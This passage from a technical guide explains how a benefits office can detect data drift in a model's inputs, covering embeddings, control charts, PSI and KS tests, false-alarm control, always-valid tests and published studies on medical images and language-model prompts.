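The office could also train a classifier to tell old applications from new ones. The office might take 1,000 applications from the reference data and 1,000 from the latest week, train on half of each and test on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy above 55% would be strong evidence of a change. If the first fault with the rents lasted all week, the best possible classifier would be right about 59% of the time.

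The classifier must also be able to represent the change. If a fault attached rents to the wrong applicants, every mean would stay the same, so a linear classifier would do no better than chance, but one built from decision trees could detect the fault. Staff must also remove anything that reveals the date. If the data included application numbers, the classifier would be right every time, even if the applicants had not changed.

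### Images and the FDA team's study

A photograph or a letter has no ready-made features to chart, so analysts usually turn it into an embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network. Similar items should get similar lists. Analysts can then measure how far each embedding is from the reference data and plot the distance on a control chart.

Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested this approach on medical images. They first tried simple statistics such as average brightness, but these couldn't separate chest X-rays from other kinds of medical image. They then compared three ways of training a network to produce embeddings. An autoencoder learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. A supervised network learns to sort labelled images into classes. Contrastive training also uses labels, but teaches the network to give images from the same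 class similar embeddings.

For each image, the team calculated the Mahalanobis distance from the training images and the cosine similarity to their average embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings A and B is

A·B / (|A| |B|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It needs no covariance matrix. The team flagged an image if its score was more than three standard deviations from the training mean.

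One task was to search a set of axial CT images, which show horizontal slices of the body, for images that show it from the front or side instead. The other was to find images that were not chest X-rays. These results are for cosine similarity, and Mahalanobis distance mostly gave similar ones.

| Task | Training method | Unusual images flagged | Ordinary images not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Autoencoder | 1.4% | 98.9% |
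| CT | Supervised | 98.0% | 83.0% |
| CT | Contrastive | 98.5% | 88.4% |
| Chest X-ray | Autoencoder | 91.2% | 94.4% |
| Chest X-ray | Supervised | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Chest X-ray | Contrastive | 93.2% | 94.8% |

The gap between 1.4% and 98% on CT images is partly due to the labels. The supervised and contrastive networks had trained on labelled examples of the images they later had to find, but an agency rarely knows in advance what its unusual inputs will look like. The chest X-ray task is more realistic because those networks learned only from labels for healthy and abnormal X-rays. The autoencoder did much better on that task, but its failure on CT images shows that an agency needs to test an embedding on examples of unusual inputs before relying on it.

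Subtler differences were harder to detect. The method flagged 85.4% of children's chest X-rays but also 14.9% of ordinary adult ones. In another test, it flagged 85.2% of chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital and 17.4% of the ordinary images.

### False flags and simulated drift

If scores were normally distributed, limits of three standard deviations would flag 0.27% of ordinary images. The best CT method flagged 11.6%, about 43 times as many, and the true figure may be higher. The published table gives 88.4% for ordinary images not flagged, but this is also the upper end of its confidence interval. The article's text gives 84.8%, which would mean 15.2% were flagged. An earlier version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024), by Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, also gives 84.8%.

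A hospital using the team's method on 100 CT images a day, four of them unusual, would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag 11 to 15. The team emphasises that its method found 98.5% of unusual CT images, while an existing method found 87.2%. But the existing method wrongly flagged only 7.6% of ordinary images, so a hospital with few unusual images might prefer it.

The team simulated a hospital receiving 100 images a day for 60 days. In the CT simulation, unusual images made up 0–1% of the daily total in the first month and 3–5% in the second. The CUSUM chart of the daily average similarity raised an alarm two days after the change. The three-sigma chart raised one on day 34, or day 37 in the earlier version. In the chest X-ray simulation, the share of unusual images rose to 2–4%, and the CUSUM chart detected the change on the first day. The earlier version gives a delay of one day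 in its text and two in its table.

The comparison may be unfair to the three-sigma chart. According to the article, the chart's limits for daily averages came from the standard deviation of individual images. The average of 100 independent images varies a tenth as much, so those limits would be ten times too wide. With correct limits, the chart might have detected the change sooner.

The published CUSUM rule also contains a sign error. It raises an alarm when the sum for downward shifts exceeds a positive threshold h, but that sum can never rise above zero. The alarm should come when the sum falls below −h. Unusual images lower the cosine similarity, so a program that followed the printed rule would never detect them. The earlier version has a correct rule, and the published charts show alarms on the low side, so the error is probably only in the text.

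The evidence on the CUSUM chart's false alarms is weak. The earlier version reports none before the change, at four settings of the allowance k, but that period lasted only 30 days. A chart that averages one false alarm every 100 days would have none in 30 days about three-quarters of the time. When the team simulated a rise in children's X-rays, the chart raised false alarms before the change. All the drifts were simulated and sudden, and the team says that real drift may be more complex. The team also notes that an alarm after children's X-rays arrive doesn't prove that age caused it, since those images came from a different source.

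### What the British hospital test found

The FAMOS study by Luis and colleagues followed roughly the steps described above, using real hospital images. A network called RAD-DINO turned 898 chest X-rays from one site into embeddings. Principal component analysis reduced these to 27 components, which accounted for 88% of the variation. The researchers then calculated T² for each image and flagged 78 images with a T² above 53.3.

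That number depended mostly on how the researchers set the limit. They drew 1,000 random samples from the same 898 images, found the value that 10% of each sample exceeded, and chose a limit near the top of those values. A limit set this way would flag slightly under 10% of almost any collection, however good or bad the images were. This was only Phase I, and the researchers did not test the limit on later images.

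The study does show why standard limits may not work for embeddings. If the 27 components had been normally distributed, only about two of the 898 images would have had a T² above 53.3. A hospital that took its limit from the normal distribution would therefore have flagged dozens of ordinary images. It is safer to set limits from the observed scores, as this study did, but high enough that a much smaller share of ordinary images exceeds them.

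The researchers reported that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems. They give the causes as fractions of 66 images and don't explain what happened to the other 12. Of the 66, 43 were poorly positioned, 16 showed implants or medical devices and 12 had artefacts, with some images in more than one group. Retaking the X-ray would not remove an implant. The researchers also don't report how many of the unflagged images had similar problems, and they deliberately sampled images with artefacts. It is therefore unclear how much better T² was than picking images at random.

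The system took an average of 20 seconds to display a newly arrived image on the dashboard. But the researchers introduced no drift, so the study can't show how long the system would take to detect it.

### Text sent to language models

Agencies increasingly use language models to read text, such as letters from applicants or questions to a chatbot. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) found in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that such text can change quickly. They studied English messages that people sent to OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024, using MAUVE, an embedding-based measure that is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike. Random samples scored 0.96 against each other, but earlier and later messages averaged only 0.54. Later messages tended to be longer and contain more detailed instructions.

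The paper also reports a "73% average loss" in performance, which means that models lost 73% of comparisons against models trained on messages like the test messages, not that accuracy fell by 73%. For changes over time, the model with older training data lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, so a large change in the text had a fairly small effect.

The distances used for images can also be used for text. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that choose from a list of options. The monitor embeds the text describing each case and measures its distance to the nearest examples in a reference pool. The embedding leaves out the options, so a new list of options doesn't look like a change in the cases. The designers used simulations to set alarm levels so that at most 5% of streams without a shift would trigger an alarm.

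Distances between embeddings are hard to interpret, and one alternative is to sort the text into ordinary categories. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that does this for a product with hundreds of millions of users. A language model labels each conversation by properties such as purpose, subject and formality. These labels and simple facts such as length make up 21 descriptions of each conversation, and only these descriptions leave the protected system. Every day, the system counts the labels and compares their shares with those in a test collection.

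The comparison uses Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no categories in common. The team converts this distance into a score that shows how much closer the shares are than a random reshuffling would be. Scores below one third count as bad and those above two thirds as good. These cutoffs have no stated false-alarm rate, so an agency that copied the system would still need control limits, which it could get by charting each share the way it would chart the share of single parents.

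Fixed categories can detect only changes that someone thought to include. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, developed a monitor that learns what to look for as text arrives. Before each new case, it uses the earlier ones to choose a score that should be higher if a change has occurred. It then calculates r, the new case's score minus the average score of a calibration set from before monitoring began, and updates a running total:

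M(new) = [1 + M(old)] × (1 + λr), starting from zero.

If nothing has changed, r averages about zero and M grows by about 1 per case on average. An alarm at M = 370 therefore comes after at least 370 cases on average. If a change makes r equal to 0.4 for every case, and λ is 0.5, M passes 370 after 23 cases. The monitor can change its score after every case, provided it does so before it receives the next one. In theory the false-alarm guarantee requires a very large calibration set, but 30 calibration cases were enough in the team's tests.

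In one test, the team raised the share of restaurant reviews that mention the atmosphere from 52% to 88%. The fastest version used a language model to suggest yes-or-no questions about the text and soon found the right one. It was only slightly slower than a monitor that was given the true direction of the change from the start. A fixed monitor based on sample sentences about atmosphere was slow, even though that was the right topic.

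The third test used notes drafted by an AI system at a San Francisco hospital, before and after a known update. The data were a model's outputs and doctors' edits, so the test is only indirect evidence about monitoring inputs. The version that used embeddings detected the update faster than the one that used questions, because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes. Staff still found the questions more useful, since they showed what had changed. However, a question may pick up something that merely accompanies the real cause.

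A benefits office that receives letters could start by labelling the reason for each application, such as job loss or illness, and charting each reason's share of the total. It could also chart the letters' embeddings to catch changes the labels miss. The office must use the same versions of the labelling and embedding models for all the letters it compares. If a supplier updates one of the models, the charts may jump even though the letters haven't changed, so the office would have to process the reference letters again with the new version before comparing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can also come from the language model that reads the letters, or from the search systems and tools it uses. A chart of the letters would not show those changes, so the office should also record the versions of that model, its search systems and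 its tools.

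## Setting alarm thresholds and keeping false alarms rare

Every chart that the benefits office adds is another source of false alarms. A single Shewhart chart with the usual limits gives one on 0.27% of days, or about once in 370 working days. If the office runs such charts on 14 unrelated features, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.0027)^14 ≈ 3.7%,

or one about every 27 days. With 50 features, it is one about every eight days.

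Many monitoring programs use significance tests instead of control limits. A test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. The program raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level, commonly 5%. That level may suit a single experiment, but 14 independent tests a day would raise at least one false alarm on about 51% of days (1 − 0.95^14). Staff will soon stop reading the alarms if false ones arrive every other day.

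False alarms for related features, such as income and rent, tend to occur on the same days. The office would then have somewhat fewer days with an alarm than these figures suggest, but more charts outside their limits on each of those days.

### Corrections for many charts

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of charts. To get back to one false alarm in 370 days across all 14 charts, the office allows each chart a daily chance of 0.0027/14, or 0.00019. This widens the limits from 3 to 3.73 standard errors, so those for mean income go from 1,315–1,485 euros to 1,294–1,506.

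This reduces the sensitivity of a Shewhart chart much more than that of a CUSUM chart. A Shewhart chart would take 316 days on average to detect a lasting rise of 28 euros, instead of 44. A CUSUM chart would need its threshold h raised from 5 to about 7.4, which would increase its average delay only from 10 days to 15. An office that monitors many features therefore has another reason to prefer CUSUM charts.

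A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05/14. It then flags the features with the k smallest p-values. Alibi Detect, an open-source drift-detection library, offers both this correction and Bonferroni, and its documentation describes Bonferroni as the more conservative.

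Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.006, 0.009, 0.013 and 0.2. Bonferroni flags only the first, because its limit is 0.0036 for every feature. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first four, because the fourth is below its limit of 0.0143. This greater sensitivity helps when a fault affects several features at once. But on a day when nothing has changed, every alarm is false, so a false discovery rate of 5% permits an alarm on one such day in 20. For daily use the office would need a much lower rate.

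### The population stability index

Banks often measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides the reference data into bins, often ten with equal numbers of cases, and compares each bin's reference share q with its share p in the new batch:

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q).

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. Lewis advised no action below 0.10, further investigation between 0.10 and 0.25, and possibly a new model above 0.25. Some monitoring programs use a single threshold of 0.2. If incomes are roughly normally distributed, a PSI of 0.2 corresponds to a change of about 180 euros in the office's mean income.

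A fixed threshold ignores the size of the batch. Even without drift, the shares in a small batch differ from the reference shares by chance, and every difference adds to the index. With B bins, n new cases and m reference cases, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, a result that *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses to check experiments. The mean of that distribution is B − 1, so without drift the average PSI is about

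(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m).

The table assumes ten bins and 30,000 reference cases.

| Cases in the batch | Average PSI without drift | Limit for one false alarm in 370 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.026 |

With 50 applications, chance alone brings the index close to 0.2. With 1,000 applications, a 100-euro fall in mean income, which is eight standard errors, would raise the index to only about 0.07.

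Potgieter and colleagues' simulations show the same problem. With no shift, the PSI for batches of 50 cases in ten bins reached 0.25 in 23.6% of trials. With a shift that had a true PSI of 0.1, 54.6% of batches of 50 reached 0.25, but only 0.03% of batches of 500 did. Under Lewis's rule, whether a bank rebuilds its model can therefore depend more on how many customers it has than on how much they have changed.

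The chi-square approximation gives too low a limit for small batches, so simulation is safer. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple method. The analyst draws many artificial batches of the right size from the reference shares, calculates the index for each, and sets the limit at the value that only the desired proportion of batches exceed. The paper also points out that the index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two datasets, so the office should merge rare categories before using it.

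### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and very large batches

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does not require bins. For every income, it compares the share of reference applicants at or below that amount with the share of new applicants. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two shares. If mean income falls by 100 euros and nothing else changes, the gap is widest at 1,350 euros, where the share rises from 45% to 55%, so D is 0.10.

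The p-value is approximately

2 × exp(−2D² × nm/(n + m)).

With 30,000 reference cases, a gap of 0.10 gives a p-value of about 0.04 in a batch of 200 and about one in a hundred million in a batch of 1,000. Unlike a fixed PSI threshold, the test accounts for batch size, but in a large enough batch it flags differences too small to matter. In du Pisanie and colleagues' example, the share of men among a bank's customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. The p-value is 0.0015, so the test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable.

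Eck and colleagues saw this problem in retail forecasts for hundreds of thousands to millions of combinations of product and shop, where the features and predictions drifted significantly while the models' accuracy stayed stable. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help much. In *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index*, a study of US cancer registries, most chi-square comparisons between years were significant even after Bonferroni correction, although the differences were small.

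The remedy is to test whether the change exceeds a tolerable amount, instead of whether there is any change. Potgieter and colleagues do this for all bins at once, with limits that depend on batch size and on the largest shift the bank will accept in any bin. The calculation is simple for one category. Single parents normally make up 30% of applicants, and the office might tolerate up to 33% and raise an alarm at three standard errors above that. The alarm threshold would be 37.5% in a batch of 1,000 and 33.4% in a batch of 100,000.

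Where possible, the tolerance should be based on the model's known weaknesses. In the first section's example, the model is wrong for 20% of applicants with incomes under 1,000 euros and 5% of the rest, so each additional percentage point of poorer applicants adds 0.15 points to the overall error rate. If the office can accept a one-point rise in that rate, it can tolerate the poorer group growing from 16% to about 23% of applicants.

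### An experiment with 30 days of false alarms

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common detectors give false alarms when they run every day. For each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from the same set of about 30,000 census records, which have 14 features and are often used to predict income. The data had no drift, so every alarm was false. The table shows the average number of days with an alarm over five repetitions. PSI used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2.

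| Batch size | PSI | KS, standard | KS, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The PSI results support the case against a fixed threshold, and show more false alarms than the formula predicts. For 14 features with ten equal bins each, the formula predicts alarms on roughly seven to ten of the 30 days at a batch size of 100, and on hardly any at 150. Sparse bins are a likely reason for the difference. Most people in these records have the same native country and no capital gains, so the remaining bins hold few cases and are often empty in a small batch. Programs commonly replace an empty bin's share with a tiny number, which makes the logarithm very large. Singh's advice to use PSI only above about 200 cases may therefore not apply to data with different features.

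Singh's results on the Bonferroni correction are not usable. Singh writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables show identical counts with and without it, for every batch size and all three tests that used it. The paper also gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. Its table of detection rates covers only the uncorrected runs, so it can't support the claim that the correction reduced sensitivity.

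The software seems to have already corrected the "standard" KS counts for multiple testing. Fourteen separate tests at 5% should give alarms on up to 15 of 30 days, not on fewer than one. Singh lists Alibi Detect among the software used, and its KS detector applies a Bonferroni correction by default, according to Seldon's reference page, *alibi_detect.cd.ks*. This default may explain the low KS counts, but it would not explain the identical counts for the other two tests. One of those, maximum mean discrepancy, compares all features in a single test and needs no correction for their number.

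Singh also added up to 20 years to people's ages, phasing in the shift over ten days and using batches of 200. At the largest shift, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of days and PSI on 84%, but maximum mean discrepancy never did, probably because the features have such different scales. One of the 14 is a survey weight that runs into the hundreds of thousands, and Singh mentions no rescaling. Without rescaling, a 20-year difference in age would hardly affect the distance between two people's records. An office that uses a distance-based test should first divide each feature by its standard deviation.

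### Seasons

Real applications also vary in ways that Singh's random batches didn't. If seasonal workers push mean income up by 60 euros every December, a CUSUM chart will raise an alarm within about four days each time. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that, for a model that classifies animal photographs, a test of equality would flag every night-time batch because the reference set also contains daytime pictures.

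The simplest remedy is to compare December with earlier Decembers. *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems* (2026) tested this on simulated customers whose activity rose and fell with the seasons. In a version where the seasonal peak gradually moved by four months, comparing each period with the one just before gave a false-event rate of 0.287. Comparing it with the same period a year earlier cut the rate to 0.0023. The yearly comparison can miss more real declines, though. In one version it found 70% of them, while comparing with the period just before found 86%.

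Seasonal centre lines also leave less reference data for estimating each line. If Mondays differ from Fridays, 100 reference days provide only 20 Mondays, and the estimated Monday mean will typically be off by more than a fifth of a standard error. In the earlier example with 16 reference days, a slightly larger error made a CUSUM chart give false alarms about three times as often. The office should adjust only for patterns that it can see clearly and has some reason to expect.

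Some permitted changes don't follow the calendar. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) lets the user name a context, such as lighting, that may vary between batches, and flags only differences that the context can't explain. The office could treat the mix of regions as a context and look for changes in income that the mix doesn't explain. But a model can still make more mistakes when a permitted context changes, so the first December alarm is useful if the developers never tested the model on December applicants.

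### Days that resemble their neighbours

A factory closure may bring in similar applicants for a week, so a high day is more likely to be followed by another. This correlation produces runs of points on one side of the centre line, which can trigger an alarm on a CUSUM or EWMA chart even when there is no lasting shift.

Suppose half of each day's deviation carries over to the next on average. The EWMA chart with λ = 0.2 has settled limits of 1,372 and 1,428 euros. Without correlation, the average would be outside these limits on 0.27% of days. The correlation makes the standard deviation of the average 1.53 times as large, so the average is outside on about 5% of days. Widening the limits to 1,357 and 1,443 euros restores the 0.27% rate but slows detection.

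The office could instead predict each day's mean from the previous day's and chart the prediction errors, which are no longer correlated. But if the daily mean rose by 28 euros and stayed there, the predictions would soon rise by half that amount, leaving only the other half in the errors. A CUSUM chart of the errors would take more than 25 days on average to raise an alarm, compared with about ten if the daily means were uncorrelated. Wider limits on the original chart are also easier to explain to staff.

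Tests that set their limits by shuffling the data need a different correction, because shuffling individual days destroys the correlation between them. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) reports that such a test, designed for a 5% false alarm rate, had a rate of 48.8% on correlated data. Shuffling blocks of consecutive observations preserves most of the correlation. In *DOMIC* (2026), this method reduced the false alarm rate on one kind of correlated data from 24.5% to between 3.5% and 5%.

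Longer blocks can be shuffled in fewer ways, which makes real changes harder to detect. In the first of these studies, the chance of detecting a real change in 120 observations fell from 70% with the shortest blocks to 22% with six blocks of 20. *DOMIC* sets the block length at five times the autocorrelation time, a measure of how long deviations persist. If 60% of each deviation carries over to the next observation, the autocorrelation time is 4 observations and each block is 20 observations long. With blocks of that length, the office would want several hundred reference days.

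### Limits from short histories

The average run length can hide the unreliability of limits set from a short reference period. Suppose half of all offices underestimate the standard error by 10% and half overestimate it by 10%. The first group gets a false alarm every 144 days on average, and the second every 1,034. The mean of the two is 589 days, which looks better than the intended 370. Yet the chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days, averaged over both groups, rises from 8% to 11%, and it is 19% for offices that underestimate the standard error.

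*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) therefore recommends a second criterion, the share of possible reference samples that would lead to an unacceptably short run length. The method for widening limits in Gandy and Kvaløy's *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (2011) controls this share directly.

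The other remedy is more reference data. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021), which covers charts of spread, and *An Adaptive Upper One-Sided Cumulative Sum Control Chart with Joint Parameter Optimization* (2026), which covers a chart for short production runs, both recommend at least 100 reference samples. This is consistent with the 100 working days suggested earlier for the office.

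### Tests that stay valid however often anyone looks

An ordinary chart will eventually give a false alarm. If it runs for an average of 370 working days before one (its average run length), the chance of at least one in 500 working days is 74%. Searching old data for the most suspicious date also makes false alarms more likely. In *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, thresholds that gave about 5% false alarms at a single date chosen in advance gave 30% to 51% when the researchers applied them to the most suspicious of all possible dates.

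Another kind of test limits the chance of ever giving a false alarm. It tracks the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with one euro, can't borrow, and bets on each new application before it arrives, at odds that are fair if nothing has changed. In that case, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 euros is at most 1 in 20, by a result called Ville's inequality. An office that raises an alarm at 20 euros therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, even if it checks after every application for years.

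The wealth M changes with each application:

M(new) = M(old) × (1 + λZ).

Z is a score between −1 and 1 that averages zero if nothing has changed, and λ is the size and direction of the bet, which the program chooses from earlier applications. If a shift lets the wealth grow by 10% per application, it passes 20 after 32 applications. Statisticians call the wealth at any moment an e-value, and a process that is fair in this sense a martingale. (The similar monitor by Zhou and colleagues in the previous section guarantees only an average run length.)

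Conformal martingales use ranks to set fair odds. If nothing has changed, a new income is equally likely to take any rank among the incomes seen so far, whatever their distribution. Older versions add each new case to the comparison set, so after a shift the set fills up with shifted cases and they no longer look unusual.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, keep the reference set fixed and work out the fair odds exactly. Suppose it contains three incomes: 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 euros. The first new income has a 1/4 chance of falling in each of the four gaps below, between and above them. If it lands above 1,800, the chance that the next one does too is 2/5, because the first suggests that incomes that high are fairly common. In general, the chance of a gap is

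(1 + earlier new cases in that gap) / (reference cases + earlier new cases + 1).

A program that bet at the original odds would slowly win money from errors in the reference sample and report a shift that hadn't happened. In nine simulated settings, Kuang and Xia's method needed 10% to 23% fewer cases than an earlier fixed-reference method to reach an 80% chance of detection. The version that tests for higher or lower values almost never detected a change in spread alone. Averaging its wealth with that of a second version, which tests for extreme values, solved this.

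They also prove that a small reference set limits any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution. With 100 reference incomes, such a test has at most a 17% chance of ever detecting a lasting rise of 28 euros. With 1,000, the maximum is about 72%. An office that keeps all 20,000 applications from 100 reference days does not have this problem.

Late shifts take longer to detect because every bet tends to lose a little before a shift, and the gambler has to win that money back afterwards. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that the earlier method's typical delay grew about ninefold when a shift came after 4,000 ordinary cases, which is 20 days at the office. Their method divides the starting money among gamblers who begin at different times and keep their share in cash until then. It detected shifts two to five times faster after 4,000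 to 8,000 ordinary cases. They also prove that the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the shift.

In both papers, "always valid" applies only when cases are independent and come from one unchanging distribution until the shift. A busy December would push the test towards a false alarm, and a week of similar applicants might too. The office therefore has to remove seasonal patterns and correlation before running the test.

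For monitoring many features at once, Dolin and colleagues recommend e-values and false-discovery control that remains valid at any time. But Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no method can combine a finite average run length with a useful limit on false discoveries at every possible stopping time. If nothing ever changes, anyone who stops at the first alarm will find that 100% of the reported changes are false, however long the wait. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review, explains that strict control, in turn, raises the threshold over time, so a late change can take very long to detect.

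Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose setting the daily error level by dividing the accepted false discovery rate by the expected monitoring time. An office that accepts a rate of 20% over an expected 250 days would set the level at 0.2/250, or 0.0008, which also guarantees an average run length of at least 1,250 days. Their method requires less evidence per feature when several features change together. With 14 features, the evidence for one changing alone must reach 14/0.0008, or 17,500, but five changing together need only 3,500 each.

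For routine monitoring, CUSUM charts are easier to run and explain than always-valid tests, and an occasional false alarm does little harm. The office might reserve an always-valid test for a major decision, such as taking the model out of service, where it wants a firm limit on the chance of acting on a false alarm.

### Choosing a threshold from staff capacity

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how many the staff can investigate properly, not on a statistical rule. Suppose an office can manage ten investigations a year and wants to keep half of them for real changes. It can then handle five false alarms in a year of 250 working days, or one every 50 working days.

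The next step is to share this allowance among the charts. Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.cvm_online module* gives a formula for a related detector that also works here. With d charts and a target of one false alarm every T days, each chart gets a daily chance of

β = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^(1/d).

If the office charts the mean and spread of 14 features, it has 28 charts (d = 28). Each chart's daily probability of a false alarm, β, is then 0.00072, or one false alarm every 1,386 days on average. Shewhart charts need limits at 3.38 standard errors to achieve this rate. CUSUM charts with k = 0.5 need a threshold of about 6.1, and they take an average of 12.5 days to detect a shift of one standard error. The formula assumes that the charts are independent.

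The office need not divide the false-alarm allowance equally among the charts. If income matters most to the model's scores, the office could give half the allowance to the chart of mean income, which may then raise a false alarm every 100 days. That chart's threshold falls to about 3.5 and its delay to about 7 days, so the model scores roughly 1,000 fewer applications before the alarm. The other 27 charts share the rest, and their delay rises only from 12.5 days to about 14.

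These thresholds are a starting point, because features are correlated with each other and so are days. The office can test the thresholds by building artificial years from its reference data, drawing blocks of consecutive days at random and keeping all the features from each day together. It runs the whole set of charts on several thousand of these years and counts the investigations, treating all alarms on the same day as one. If there are more than five investigations a year on average, it raises the thresholds and repeats the test.

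The office should then work out how many people the model would score before each chart detected a shift large enough to matter. If that number is too high, lowering the thresholds would only produce alarms that nobody has time to investigate, so the office has to drop less important charts, combine related features or find more staff.

After a year, an office can compare the number of false alarms it had with the number it expected. If it expected five, 11 or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 70. An office that investigates 11 alarms and finds no cause for any of them should recalculate its limits, first checking whether its reference period was too short or missed a season.

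## Finding out whether a shift has made the outputs wrong

An alarm from a control chart is evidence that the benefits office's inputs have changed, but the model may still be as accurate as before. The scores can also become less accurate while every chart stays within its limits. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Scores as accurate as before | Scores less accurate |
|---|---|---|
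| Inputs stable | An ordinary week | A new rule counts partners' incomes |
| Inputs have drifted | Fewer applicants earn under 1,000 euros | A new form records three months' income as one |

In the first section's example, the model was wrong about 20% of applicants with incomes under 1,000 euros and 5% of everyone else. If the poorer group shrinks from 16% to 8% of applicants, a chart of its share will soon trigger an alarm, even though the overall error rate falls from 7.4% to 6.2%.

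Real data contain such cases too. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested drift detectors on 14 shifts. They classed seven of the shifts as harmless because accuracy fell by less than 4.8 percentage points or rose. In one of these, which used census data on incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors they tried raised an alarm in practically every run. Their definition of harmless is generous, though. It would include a loss of 4.5 points, which at the office would mean nine more wrong predictions a day.

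### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

The best-known test on real drift comes from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020, and a model for detecting 14 findings such as pneumonia. They repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one 30-day window with 500 from an earlier window, using maximum mean discrepancy on image embeddings combined with the model's outputs. This method detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay, but the model's ROC-AUC, averaged over the findings, barely changed.

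One interpretation is that the drift was harmless, because the model still ranked X-rays about as well as before even though the patients had changed. A hospital that withdrew the model after the alarm would then have lost a working tool.

Alternatively, the average may have hidden some harm. If ROC-AUC for one of the 14 findings dropped from 0.85 to 0.71, the average would fall by only 0.01. When the researchers artificially raised the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings were more sensitive. Those individual scores were also very noisy, so monitoring all of them would bring back the problem of false alarms.

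The labels came from CheXpert, a program that extracts findings from radiologists' reports. Its 14 categories don't include COVID-19, so no score could measure whether the model recognised the new disease. Kore and colleagues point out that drift can also affect automatic labelling, which could hide a real loss of accuracy.

The experiments also showed that a general-purpose detector can be more sensitive to some shifts than to others. With 4,000 X-rays in each sample, it detected a change when the researchers replaced 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35. For patients over 65, they had to replace 30%, which raised that group's share from 62% to about 73%. A simple chart of the share of patients over 65 would have crossed its upper limit at about 64%. With samples of 500, the detector never detected an increase in male patients, even when the researchers replaced half the sample with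 men. It had detected the shift caused by COVID-19 with samples of that size, presumably because the pandemic changed the X-rays much more. The benefits office would need 20 working days to collect a sample of 4,000 applications.

Dolin and colleagues recommend testing separately for a shift in the data and for a loss of performance. The performance test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, which someone has to choose in advance. This test normally needs ground-truth labels.

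### How often the relation to the outcome changes

If most harmful shifts were covariate shifts, the office could learn a lot about harm from its inputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found the opposite in tabular data. They trained models on census and traffic data from one place or year and tested them on another, and examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. In 87.2% of the pairs, concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%.)

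They divided a loss by cause, using a method that compares the two datasets on the kinds of case that both contain. If people with the same features have different outcomes in the two places, the resulting loss counts as concept shift. The rest of the loss comes from a different mix of people. A model trained in California lost 10.3 points in Puerto Rico, and concept shift accounted for 89% of that. The researchers suspect that the data lacks relevant features, such as local economic conditions that affect income.

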